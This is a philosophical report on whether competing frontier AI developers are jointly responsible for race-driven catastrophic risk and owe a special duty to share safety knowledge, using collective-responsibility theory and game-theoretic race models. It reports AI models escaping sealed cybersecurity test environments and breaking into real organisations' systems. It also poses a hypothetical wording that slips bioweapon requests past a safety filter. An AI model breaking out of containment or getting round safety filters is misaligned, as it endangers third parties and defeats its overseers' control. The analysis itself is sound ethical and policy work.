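# Joint responsibility of racing AI developers for a collectively created catastrophic hazard

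## What does it mean to be responsible together?

Joint responsibility is responsibility that several agents bear together for one outcome, as the factories along a river may for the state of its water. A handful of companies now compete to build more capable AI models, and several of them say the competition itself makes a catastrophe more likely. The question is whether they are jointly responsible for that danger, and whether that would give them a stricter duty to share what they know about safety than ordinary helpfulness does.

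Suppose an AI company uses a filter, a second model that reads each request and blocks those asking for help with a biological weapon. The company's testers find a way to word such requests that gets past the filter nearly every time. Its rivals use filters of the same design. The company can fix its own filter within the week and keep quiet. It can also tell its rivals how the trick works, but that would take staff time, reveal something about its methods and save competitors some expense. Does it owe them the finding, even though it has no contract with any of them?

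Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, a rival, Anthropic, reviewed its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had reached the open internet from tests that should have been sealed off, and had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that also worked for other AI companies. Within days, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident and related ones at other labs. Meta soon confirmed a case too. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Six weeks later,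 Google confirmed three break-ins by its own model. The four companies' separate announcements spanned seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic urged other labs to review their own tests, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By writing "as if", it conceded that others had a part in the failure. It also had some luck in how the news reached other labs, because Irregular worked for all four companies and says it notified the relevant ones in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The company with the leaky filter has no such go-between. If it stays silent, its rivals may learn of the leak only when somebody exploits it.

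### Who the developers are, and what counts as catastrophic

A frontier developer ("developer" for short) is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The closest thing to a list of developers is the membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety and security of such models. In June 2026 its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This list is a rough guide, since the Forum hopes to extend its work to frontier companies outside its membership, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as typical of the firms that California's frontier AI law covers.

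According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above $500 million a year.

The same statute, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets a usable minimum for "catastrophic". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The harm must come from a single incident, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill. Many people who worry about AI have far larger disasters in mind, up to the end of humanity, and these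 also meet the definition.

The word "contribute" in that definition means that a developer need not be the only cause. But the definition applies to one developer and one incident at a time. It does not separately cover the kind of danger that raises the question of joint responsibility, which is danger that grows out of a race. In a race, developers compete, and each one's speed gives the others a reason to go faster or take less care.

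In this report, "safety knowledge" means findings about how AI models fail or cause harm, methods of testing for these problems, and ways to prevent them. "Pooling" means making that knowledge available to the other developers through any channel. The trick that beats the filter is safety knowledge, and the company is deciding whether to pool it.

### Looking back and looking forward

A tenant leaves a bath running, and water comes through the kitchen ceiling below. He has backward-looking responsibility for the damage, which means he must answer for what he did and deserves blame unless he has a good excuse. The landlord did nothing wrong, but she must get the ceiling repaired. She has forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent or repair a harm whether or not she is to blame for it.

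The person who caused a harm is often also the one responsible for remedying it, and some philosophers think the second responsibility is grounded in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes how David Lyons and Iris Young both reason from who caused a harm to who must remedy it. Robert Goodin objects that the agent who caused the harm is sometimes unable to remedy it. The entry concludes that causation cannot be the only ground, because ability, cost and fairness also matter.

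The company with the leaky filter did not build its rivals' filters, and nobody could blame it for their weakness. But it may be the only agent able to warn them, so it could have a forward-looking responsibility to do so without being found at fault. Forward-looking responsibility also requires less of an agent. The agent need only be able to carry out the task, while blame requires that it could have known better and done otherwise.

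### The group and its members

A second distinction is between distributive responsibility, which falls on a group and on each person or firm in it, and non-distributive responsibility, which falls on the group alone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted the possibilities into four arrangements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* illustrates with everyday cases.

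- A whole crew loses its shore leave because a few sailors misbehaved. The group pays, though most of its members did nothing wrong.
- Many people drive home drunk, and one of them hits somebody. All share the fault, but only one has caused an injury.
- A mob loots a shop. Each looter has added to the damage, and the ringleaders have added most.
- A university department promises to supervise a student's dissertation. The two professors who had agreed to do it leave, nobody else is willing, and the department breaks its promise. The department is at fault as a department, even if no remaining member ever promised anything.

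The looters' responsibility is distributive, unlike the department's. The drunk drivers are harder to classify, and their case most resembles that of several developers who take similar risks when only one has an accident. Feinberg thought many people would hold the whole group liable when only luck separates the one who did harm from the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia takes the opposite view, that the other drivers may be at least as blameworthy as the one who hit somebody, but he alone is responsible for the accident. Neither view quite fits a race, because racing developers give each other reasons to take risks and drunk drivers usually do not.

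Some philosophers reserve the term "collective responsibility" for cases like the department's. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, argues that such responsibility belongs to the group and cannot be divided among its members. Peter French, a leading defender of the view that groups can be blameworthy, agrees that blaming a group does not by itself settle whether its members are to blame, though he adds that many of them often will be.

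If responsibility for the race belonged only to the developers as a group, nobody could be called on to meet it, because the group has no office, budget or representative. Anyone who argues that joint responsibility requires Google or OpenAI to do something in particular has to show how the group's responsibility gives that company a duty to do it.

### Why one can blame a company, and why a set of companies is harder

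Many philosophers have doubted that one can blame a group at all. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", arguing that people are guilty only for conduct they themselves thought wrong. Later critics argue more mildly that blame requires intention, and that groups cannot intend anything because they have no minds.

French answers by looking at how a company decides. In the Internet Encyclopedia's account of his work, a corporation has an internal decision structure. It consists of a chart showing who holds which position and who reports to whom, and rules for telling the company's decisions from its employees' private ones. When an engineer reports a fault, a manager assesses it and a board votes to delay a product, the structure turns their separate acts into one act of the company, done for the company's reasons. French once called corporations moral persons but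 later settled for "moral actors".

Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by asking what any agent needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they answer that an agent needs a picture of how things are, a set of aims, and the capacity to process both and act on them. A company can have all of these. To deserve blame, it must also face a serious matter, understand what is at stake, and have control over what it does. Control is the weak point, because List and Pettit do not explain how a group controls its actions beyond the control its members have. They reply that control is just as puzzling in a human being, and that a company and its employees can both have it at once, since the company decides on a course of action and its employees carry it out.

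An organisation is a corporate agent if its decision procedures let it form aims and act on them, and an AI developer looks like a clear example. One of the standard tests of whether an organisation is fit for blame is whether it can correct itself in response to criticism, and Anthropic passes it. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026, found signs that its models had reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It then published an account of its failings and a list of changes.

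Manuel Velasquez raises the serious objection that people write and apply a company's policies, so moral responsibility belongs to those people, each according to their part. But he accepts that the company itself may have to compensate victims. The department example also shows why it is hard to hold only individuals responsible, since commitments outlast the staff who made them. The case for treating one developer as a single responsible agent still seems strong enough to build on.

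Peter French distinguishes a conglomerate, which has an identity beyond its present members, from an aggregate, which is merely a collection of people. On most accounts, only a conglomerate can bear blame as a group. Rival AI developers look much more like an aggregate, or what this report will call an unorganised group, meaning several agents with no common decision procedure. They have no joint board, and each wants the others to fall behind.

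The developers are somewhat more connected than a crowd of strangers, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member firms have already exchanged information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous capabilities, under a voluntary agreement that "enables signatories to share" it. So the company with the leaky filter has a way to share information if it belongs to the Forum. But the agreement does not create a body that could decide, for all of them, how fast to train the next model.

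Virginia Held, Tracy Isaacs and Christopher Kutz have each proposed a way to bridge this gap. Separate sections below cover Held on strangers who fail to organise, Isaacs on agents who share a goal, and Kutz on those who take part in what others do.

### Two kinds of duty

If the company ought to tell its rivals about the filter, this could be a duty of general beneficence or a special obligation. General beneficence is the duty all agents have to help others or prevent harm when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. The company would have this duty simply because it can prevent a great deal of harm with a modest sacrifice. A special obligation would rest on something the company did or promised, or on a group it belongs to, so other agents would lack it. For example, a cyclist who notices broken glass on a cycle path has a reason of beneficence to clear it away, while the man who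 dropped the bottle has a special obligation to do so.

The duties differ first in who owes them. Beneficence applies to every cyclist who comes past, while only the man with the bottle has the special obligation. A university laboratory that discovered the hole in the filter would have the same reason of beneficence to report it as a developer would, but it would not have any special obligation that might come from taking part in a race.

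In practice, beneficence and special obligations would most often differ in how much they require someone to sacrifice. A cyclist with a train to catch may ride on, but the man who dropped the bottle should probably stay and clean up, even if he misses his train. Similarly, beneficence might not require a developer to give up a finding worth several months' lead over its competitors, but a special obligation might. Special obligations also have limits, but they can require a greater sacrifice than beneficence does.

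Beneficence usually leaves a good deal of discretion as well. Nobody can help everyone, so an agent may choose whom to help, when, and by what means, and a developer might reasonably say that it does its share by paying for academic safety research. A special obligation fixes more of this in advance. It has a particular content and particular people to whom the agent owes it. (Those people may be the members of the public who would suffer from an attack, with the rival companies merely the ones who need the information.)

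The difference in discretion between beneficence and a special obligation shrinks in an emergency. Someone alone beside a drowning child has no real choice about whom to help, and a developer that is the only one to know of a dangerous hole may be in much the same position. If so, beneficence may demand nearly as much of it as a special obligation would.

Breaching a special obligation creates duties that a breach of beneficence normally does not. The cyclist who rode past the glass may deserve criticism, but she does not normally owe the next rider a new tyre. The man who dropped the glass owes the rider a tyre and an apology. If the company kept quiet about the trick and somebody later used it against a rival's model, the company would be open to reproach for a breach of beneficence. If it had breached a special obligation, it would also owe those it had wronged an explanation and some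 help in repairing the harm.

The question about the filter has two rival answers. The first is that the developers are jointly responsible for the danger because they produce it together, with each one's pace pushing the others to go faster. On this view, each developer has a special obligation to pool its safety knowledge with the others, and this obligation is stricter than a duty of beneficence.

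On the second view, the separate-responsibility view, each developer is responsible only for its own models and conduct. A developer that shares a finding with its rivals may be fulfilling a duty of beneficence, but taking part in the race did not oblige it to share.

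## Do the developers create the danger together, or does each create its own?

The two answers about the filter differ partly on the factual question of whether the companies raise one another's chances of causing a catastrophe or each creates only its own hazard. The evidence suggests that each developer would be somewhat dangerous alone and that rivals probably make it more so, but nobody has measured by how much.

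### Separate risks, race risk and spread

If five restaurants in a row each have a small chance of a kitchen fire and the cooks ignore one another, the risks are separate. The street's chance of a fire is just the five chances combined, and closing one restaurant leaves the other four exactly as dangerous as before.

Now suppose the restaurants compete to serve lunch quickly. When one cuts its waiting time, the cooks next door start leaving pans unattended to keep up. A fire still starts in one kitchen, but the neighbours' speed helped make its cooks careless. This is race risk, in which one developer's speed makes the others less careful.

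One AI developer's advance or lapse can also spread to the others, as a fire in one restaurant's kitchen can spread to the rest through a shared roof space. Advances spread when rivals copy a method, or when a company publishes a capable model for anyone to download. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects the risks that come with new capabilities to spread beyond the "few frontier laboratories" that first produce them. Lapses spread too. Irregular's test environment gave four companies much the same problem, and a trick that beats one company's filter works on every filter of the same design.

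We can tell race risk from separate risks by asking how the other developers would act if one closed. They would take more care if there were race risk, but would change nothing if the risks were separate. To test for spread, we would ask whether the closed company had anything, good or bad, that would have reached its rivals.

Practices that spread danger can also slow the race. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. He acknowledges that real publication is late and partial, and that it also reaches foreign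 rivals.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small game-theoretic model to explain why a company that fears a disaster would respond to a rival by taking less care.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

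A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is low.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*.

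- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* times *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, cutting never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

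If two teams have full enmity and a *μ* of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls by half, the two-team race becomes completely safe, but the five-team race still has a 60% chance of disaster.

In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway. All the danger therefore comes from the race, even though the AI that causes the disaster always belongs to a single team. Similarly, tracing a real catastrophe to one company's AI would not show that the company had created the risk alone.

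Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in the formula, and also in the version of the model where every team knows every other team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, start from different assumptions and reach the more usual result that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

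Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving the teams more information can raise the risk. In the two-team race with full enmity and a *μ* of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if the teams learn each other's as well. When everything is public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, because a large lead lets it do so without losing the race. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill counts for little.

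Armstrong's result concerns information about the teams' capabilities, not about how to make an AI safer, so it is no argument against pooling safety knowledge. Even as a claim about capabilities, it may not apply to the present race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. Secrecy makes their race harder to restrain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before the other responds, and so is more tempted to break a mutual slowdown. The newer model seems more realistic on this point, since real developers respond to each other all the time, while Armstrong's teams choose once and never get to respond.

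### Five developers, one of which leaves

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%. Suppose also that one percentage point of each developer's 2% comes from its own technology and habits, and the other comes from the pressure of its four rivals, each of which adds a quarter of a point.

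Then one developer shuts down. Each of the other four has one fewer rival, so its risk drops to 1.75%, and the total risk drops to 1 − 0.9825<sup>4</sup>, or 6.8%.

| Situation | Risk per developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers race | 2% | 9.6% |
| One leaves, and the rest hurry as before | 2% | 7.8% |
| One leaves, and the rest hurry less | 1.75% | 6.8% |
| All five stay, but nobody presses anybody | 1% | 4.9% |

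The closure lowers the total by 2.8 percentage points. About 1.8 points come from removing the company's own models and about 0.9 from its rivals hurrying less (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). So about a third of the reduction comes from changes at other companies.

If the fifth developer had stayed and made its own models perfectly safe without slowing down, it would have removed its own 2% risk but still added a quarter of a percentage point to each rival's. A company that checks only its own models will never find that added risk. No company can reach the bottom row of the table alone, because the pressure disappears only if all five slow down.

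The example assumes that rivals relax by a predictable amount when a competitor leaves. Gan's model instead has three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each bears a third of the hazard that its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning a commercial prize. When all three race, they spend half their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two only cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule made all three cut their research almost to nothing, it would fall to 6%.

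If one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow a little when the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, but speed up when the prize is small. Labs may also respond to better safety research by racing faster. In Gan's model, when safety research became more productive, the added speed offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

These figures describe a scenario, so they cannot show that real labs race this hard. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend 50%. His model does show why it may be impossible to say what share of a danger the race causes. If Gan removes the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, he closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab bear the full hazard of its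 own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Neither order is correct, because each force makes the other stronger.

### What people inside the race report

People can behave as these models predict when they play a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to the opponent's previous move. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. But players in a game have no safety team, regulator or reputation to consider, so what developers report about themselves matters more.

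In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and called for a way to slow or pause development across the frontier. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, they wrote, but that would achieve much less, and a slowdown that let the "least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. Clark told CNN that developing AI was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

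The following month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

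Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints comments from some signatories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default "rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest" and to accept the most risk. This is almost the same trade-off between safety and speed as in Armstrong's model.

The signatories did not agree on much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. The signatories were also a small minority of staff. thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

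In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further in *An Alien Mind*, calling racing ahead at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (getting an AI to do what people would consider right, and checking that it does) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet he explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He doubted that greatly speeding up this research was right for the field as a whole.

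Two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving what he saw as a race between his employer and OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

The people who made these statements know their companies well, but most of them also have a reason to stress the pressure, since it makes their own speed look less like a choice. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement by saying "They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics suspected the big companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not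 think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

Some evidence supports Sinofsky. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach in July had forced the company to pause model training. So a developer can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for the others. But this doesn't show that competitive pressure has no effect, because a developer that is able to stop can still be hurrying because of its rivals.

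Pachocki's essay seems the best evidence because he connects competitive pressure to a particular decision. He names a line of research that OpenAI pursues in order to keep up, and says he is not convinced everyone should be accelerating it. This is harder to dismiss as public relations than a general complaint about competition would be. It shows that a rival's pace affects what a developer builds, but not which precautions, if any, OpenAI dropped as a result.

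### Evidence that less of the danger is shared

Companies in the same race take different degrees of care. Anthropic's worry about the least cautious actors makes sense only if some are more cautious than others. Individual companies can also improve. Lehane lists safeguards that OpenAI introduced for its GPT-6 Astra model, including an alignment test that a model must pass before it is used more widely inside the company. When two developers face similar pressure and one takes far greater risks, the pressure cannot explain the difference. A realistic version of the five-developer example would give each company its own figure, and the share due to rivals might be small for the most careless company.

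Some harms also trace to one firm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems from OpenAI's own test environment, and no other developer took part. The race could still have contributed if haste weakened OpenAI's precautions, as in Armstrong's model, but the break-in could equally have been an ordinary mistake. Blaming the race for a particular accident requires evidence that the company skipped or shortened a precaution to save time.

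Pressure also comes from outside the group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. If fear of China drives some of the haste, the American companies would feel that pressure even if they stopped competing with one another. The example leaves this out, so it may exaggerate how much they could achieve by slowing down together.

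Competition may not lower safety in the first place. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies usually have good commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and accidents can lead to regulation. Being first may also bring little advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is so, companies have less reason to cut corners.

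Askell and colleagues nevertheless expected these incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is and many of the people it might harm are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns of harm to third parties, and adds that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

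Experts disagree about whether competition will make developers reckless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they knew that great harm was probable. Another comment was that developers would want to avoid the backlash from "an AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, so anyone who says that it has must show the effect in the setting concerned. For frontier AI, the strongest evidence so far comes from theoretical models, a laboratory game and the testimony of insiders.

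Faster development might even provide some protection. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. If that argument is correct, a developer that slows down reduces the pressure on its rivals but also delays tools that could protect everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh give a reason for doubt, because firms in their model care only about profit and may still hold back. Both firms lose all future profits if a disaster happens, and the danger grows as the leading model gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer profitable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, both can race if each expects the other to race, or both can hold back if each expects restraint. Developers in that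 middle range could not blame their haste only on the technology or the market, because their expectations about each other would help determine whether they raced.

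## Can rivals with no common organisation be blamed for failing to act?

Developers in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model might either race or hold back, and it seems natural to say that they ought to hold back together. But they have no joint board that could choose restraint, and it is hard to blame a group for not doing something it had no way of deciding to do. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in her 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* that such a group can sometimes be responsible, and that it may be at fault for failing to create a way of deciding.

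### Held's argument

In Held's best-known example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another. Nobody is in charge. They could stop the attack together, but nobody tries to.

Held starts from the conditions for holding a single person responsible. One is that he must be aware of the nature of his act, and not believe he is doing something else. In her illustration, recounted in Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016), a man who throws an explosive through the window of a house is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he did not know anyone was home. But a man who rings a doorbell is not responsible if, unknown to him, somebody has connected the bell to a bomb. His ignorance excuses him because the danger was "thoroughly unascertainable".

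Held thinks a random collection can meet this condition too. The passengers see the assault and know that it is wrong, so we may say that the group is aware of it, even if we cannot establish who noticed what. She does not suppose that the group has a mind of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the passengers must also have been able to prevent the harm together and have chosen not to. When the right action is as obvious as it is in the subway car, Held considers the group responsible for "its failure to act as a group". This responsibility is distributive, so every passenger bears some of it, though she allows that their shares may differ greatly.

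Often the right action is less obvious. In another of Held's examples, several people come across an injured man whom none of them can rescue alone. They argue about how to help him until he bleeds to death. Held considers them responsible for failing to turn themselves into an organised group "capable of taking action rather than inaction", which they could have done by taking a vote or putting one person in charge. It would be unfair to blame them for not carrying out the best rescue plan, since they did not know which plan was best.

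Held has two standards. If any reasonable person can see what the group should do, the group is responsible for not doing it. If that isn't clear, its members may still be responsible for not organising themselves to decide, but none of them is responsible for failing to take the action that an organised group would have taken.

### Does blame require a group that can act?

Stanley Bates replied in 1971 that Held's groups are less random than she suggests, because their members face the same emergency and can talk to one another. In Petersson's account of the objection (*Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, 2007), every group in Held's thought experiments has at least an informal way of deciding and discusses what it might do. If Bates is right, Held has shown only that loosely organised groups can be responsible, and a completely unorganised one might still be exempt.

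Held could accept most of Bates's objection. The injured man died because his rescuers could talk to each other but had no way to settle their argument. The objection does narrow her claim to people who can communicate, but this hardly excuses the developers, because they communicate constantly.

Petersson has a deeper worry about blame. Held mentioned deserving blame as a possible further condition of responsibility but chose not to use it, so one can accept her conclusion and still doubt that the group deserves blame. Petersson thinks that moral responsibility in the usual sense does imply blame, and that people deserve blame for what they knowingly and willingly do or fail to do. On this view, a blameworthy group must be an agent of some kind.

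He sets the bar for agency low, however. A group needs no board or voting rule. It is enough that its members think about what the group could do, and that these thoughts explain how they behave. He tests the idea on two people who could save a man trapped under a girder, but only by lifting it together. They fail to lift it, and he dies. Who is to blame depends on why they failed:

- If they had no way to communicate, nobody is to blame.
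- If one or both refused to think about what they could do together, each person who refused is individually to blame for the consequences.
- If both agreed that a sudden joint pull would work, but argued over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the man died, the two of them may be to blame as a group.

Torbjörn Tännsjö would drop the requirement of agency. He compares collective responsibility to strict liability, the legal rule that makes a manufacturer pay for harm its product causes, even when the manufacturer is not at fault. Petersson answers that the law uses strict liability mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, so the comparison cannot show that a group deserves blame. Without some test of agency, any two people who failed to lift the girder would be equally responsible, even if they had never heard of the accident.

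Petersson seems right about blame. But Tännsjö's approach may still be useful for forward-looking responsibility, which concerns only who should prevent a harm. A government could reasonably make all the developers contribute to a common safety body without first proving that they ever thought of themselves as a group.

### The passenger who tried

Schmid changes the subway case to challenge Held's view. The attacker is now much stronger than any one passenger, though two could stop him with very little organisation. One passenger calls the police and then asks the others to help her. They avoid her eyes. She does everything she can without putting her life in danger, but the victim suffers further harm before the police arrive.

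The passenger belongs to the group that failed to act, so on Held's view she bears some of the responsibility, perhaps a small share. Schmid thinks she is not to blame at all. Defining the group as only the other passengers does not solve the problem, because the failure was that they did not act together with her.

Schmid also asks what each passenger is supposed to be responsible for. No passenger could have overpowered the attacker alone, or had a duty to try. Each could have tried to organise the others, but failing to do that is an individual fault, and it does not explain how the group as a whole failed to stop the assault.

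Schmid's own explanation rests on a kind of shared awareness. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a bus, saw a shabbily dressed man, and did not realise he was looking at himself in a mirror. Schmid imagines Mach seeing the man in the mirror rudely block an elderly person's way. Mach would know that the man was doing wrong, but not that he himself was the man. In the same way, Schmid argues, each passenger might know that somebody ought to stop the attack, but the passengers might not recognise together that "we" ought to. Once they do recognise it, the failure belongs to all of them as a group. The blame then passes to those who refused to join in, because they did nothing to organise the group and prevented it from acting.

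A defender of Held could make a smaller change, holding every member responsible except those who did all they reasonably could. This leaves Schmid's question about the group's own failure unanswered, but it leads to the same conclusion about the passengers. A developer that seriously tried to organise the others would not be to blame if they refused.

### Chant's standoff

Sara Rachel Chant offers a case in which everyone has an excuse. As Schmid retells it, three people hold one another at gunpoint, with A aiming at B, B at C, and C at A. Whoever shoots first will surely be shot, and if anyone lowers a gun, any of them might die in the chaos that follows. Nearby, a child is dying of thirst. The three could save the child if each gave up the last sip of water in his flask.

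Chant concludes that none of the three gunmen in the standoff is individually responsible for keeping his gun up or for the child's death, but that they are responsible together. This is non-distributive responsibility. AI developers describe their own situation in much the same way, each saying that it cannot safely slow down alone. If their situation really were like the standoff, the group would be responsible for the danger, but no particular company would have to do anything about it.

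Schmid objects that Chant does not explain what makes the child's death the group's own omission. He thinks the natural answer is that the three choose to threaten each other when they could be helping the child. This answer again depends on their individual choices, so they may be individually to blame.

The comparison with developers is also weak in two ways. A gunman who lowers his weapon may die, while a developer that slows down loses money and part of its lead. The three gunmen can also presumably speak, and one of them would lose nothing by proposing that they all lower their guns on a count of three. Although the danger of acting alone excuses a person for not doing so, it does not excuse him for failing to suggest that everyone act together.

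### How developers differ from passengers

The developers are easier to blame than Held's strangers for several reasons, including that there are few of them. Petersson doubts that a country's whole population could be to blame for failing to overthrow a dictator, since some people won't know of the possibility and others will have no way to reach one another. A handful of companies that answer each other's proposals in public have neither excuse. Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on, but it does not stop them from openly proposing a limit or asking a government to approve one.

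The developers are also well informed. Nobody knows which new capability might lead to a catastrophe, but the developers know there is a risk, like a man who throws an explosive into a house that may be empty. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who predicts "further transformative capabilities", admits that he does not know what they will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. A developer that has read this cannot later say that the danger could not have been known.

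Each developer is also a corporate agent, which gives it an advantage over a frightened passenger. It can assign staff to the problem, sign an agreement, and keep to it after those staff have left.

Other differences weaken the case. The passengers can see an assault, while the developers face a risk whose size experts dispute. Developers can also reasonably disagree about whether to slow down, share more safety knowledge, or hurry to build defences. Held's first standard, which applies when the right action is obvious, therefore does not fit the race as a whole. Her second standard fits much better, because under it developers who do not know what they should do together can still be responsible for not setting up a way to decide.

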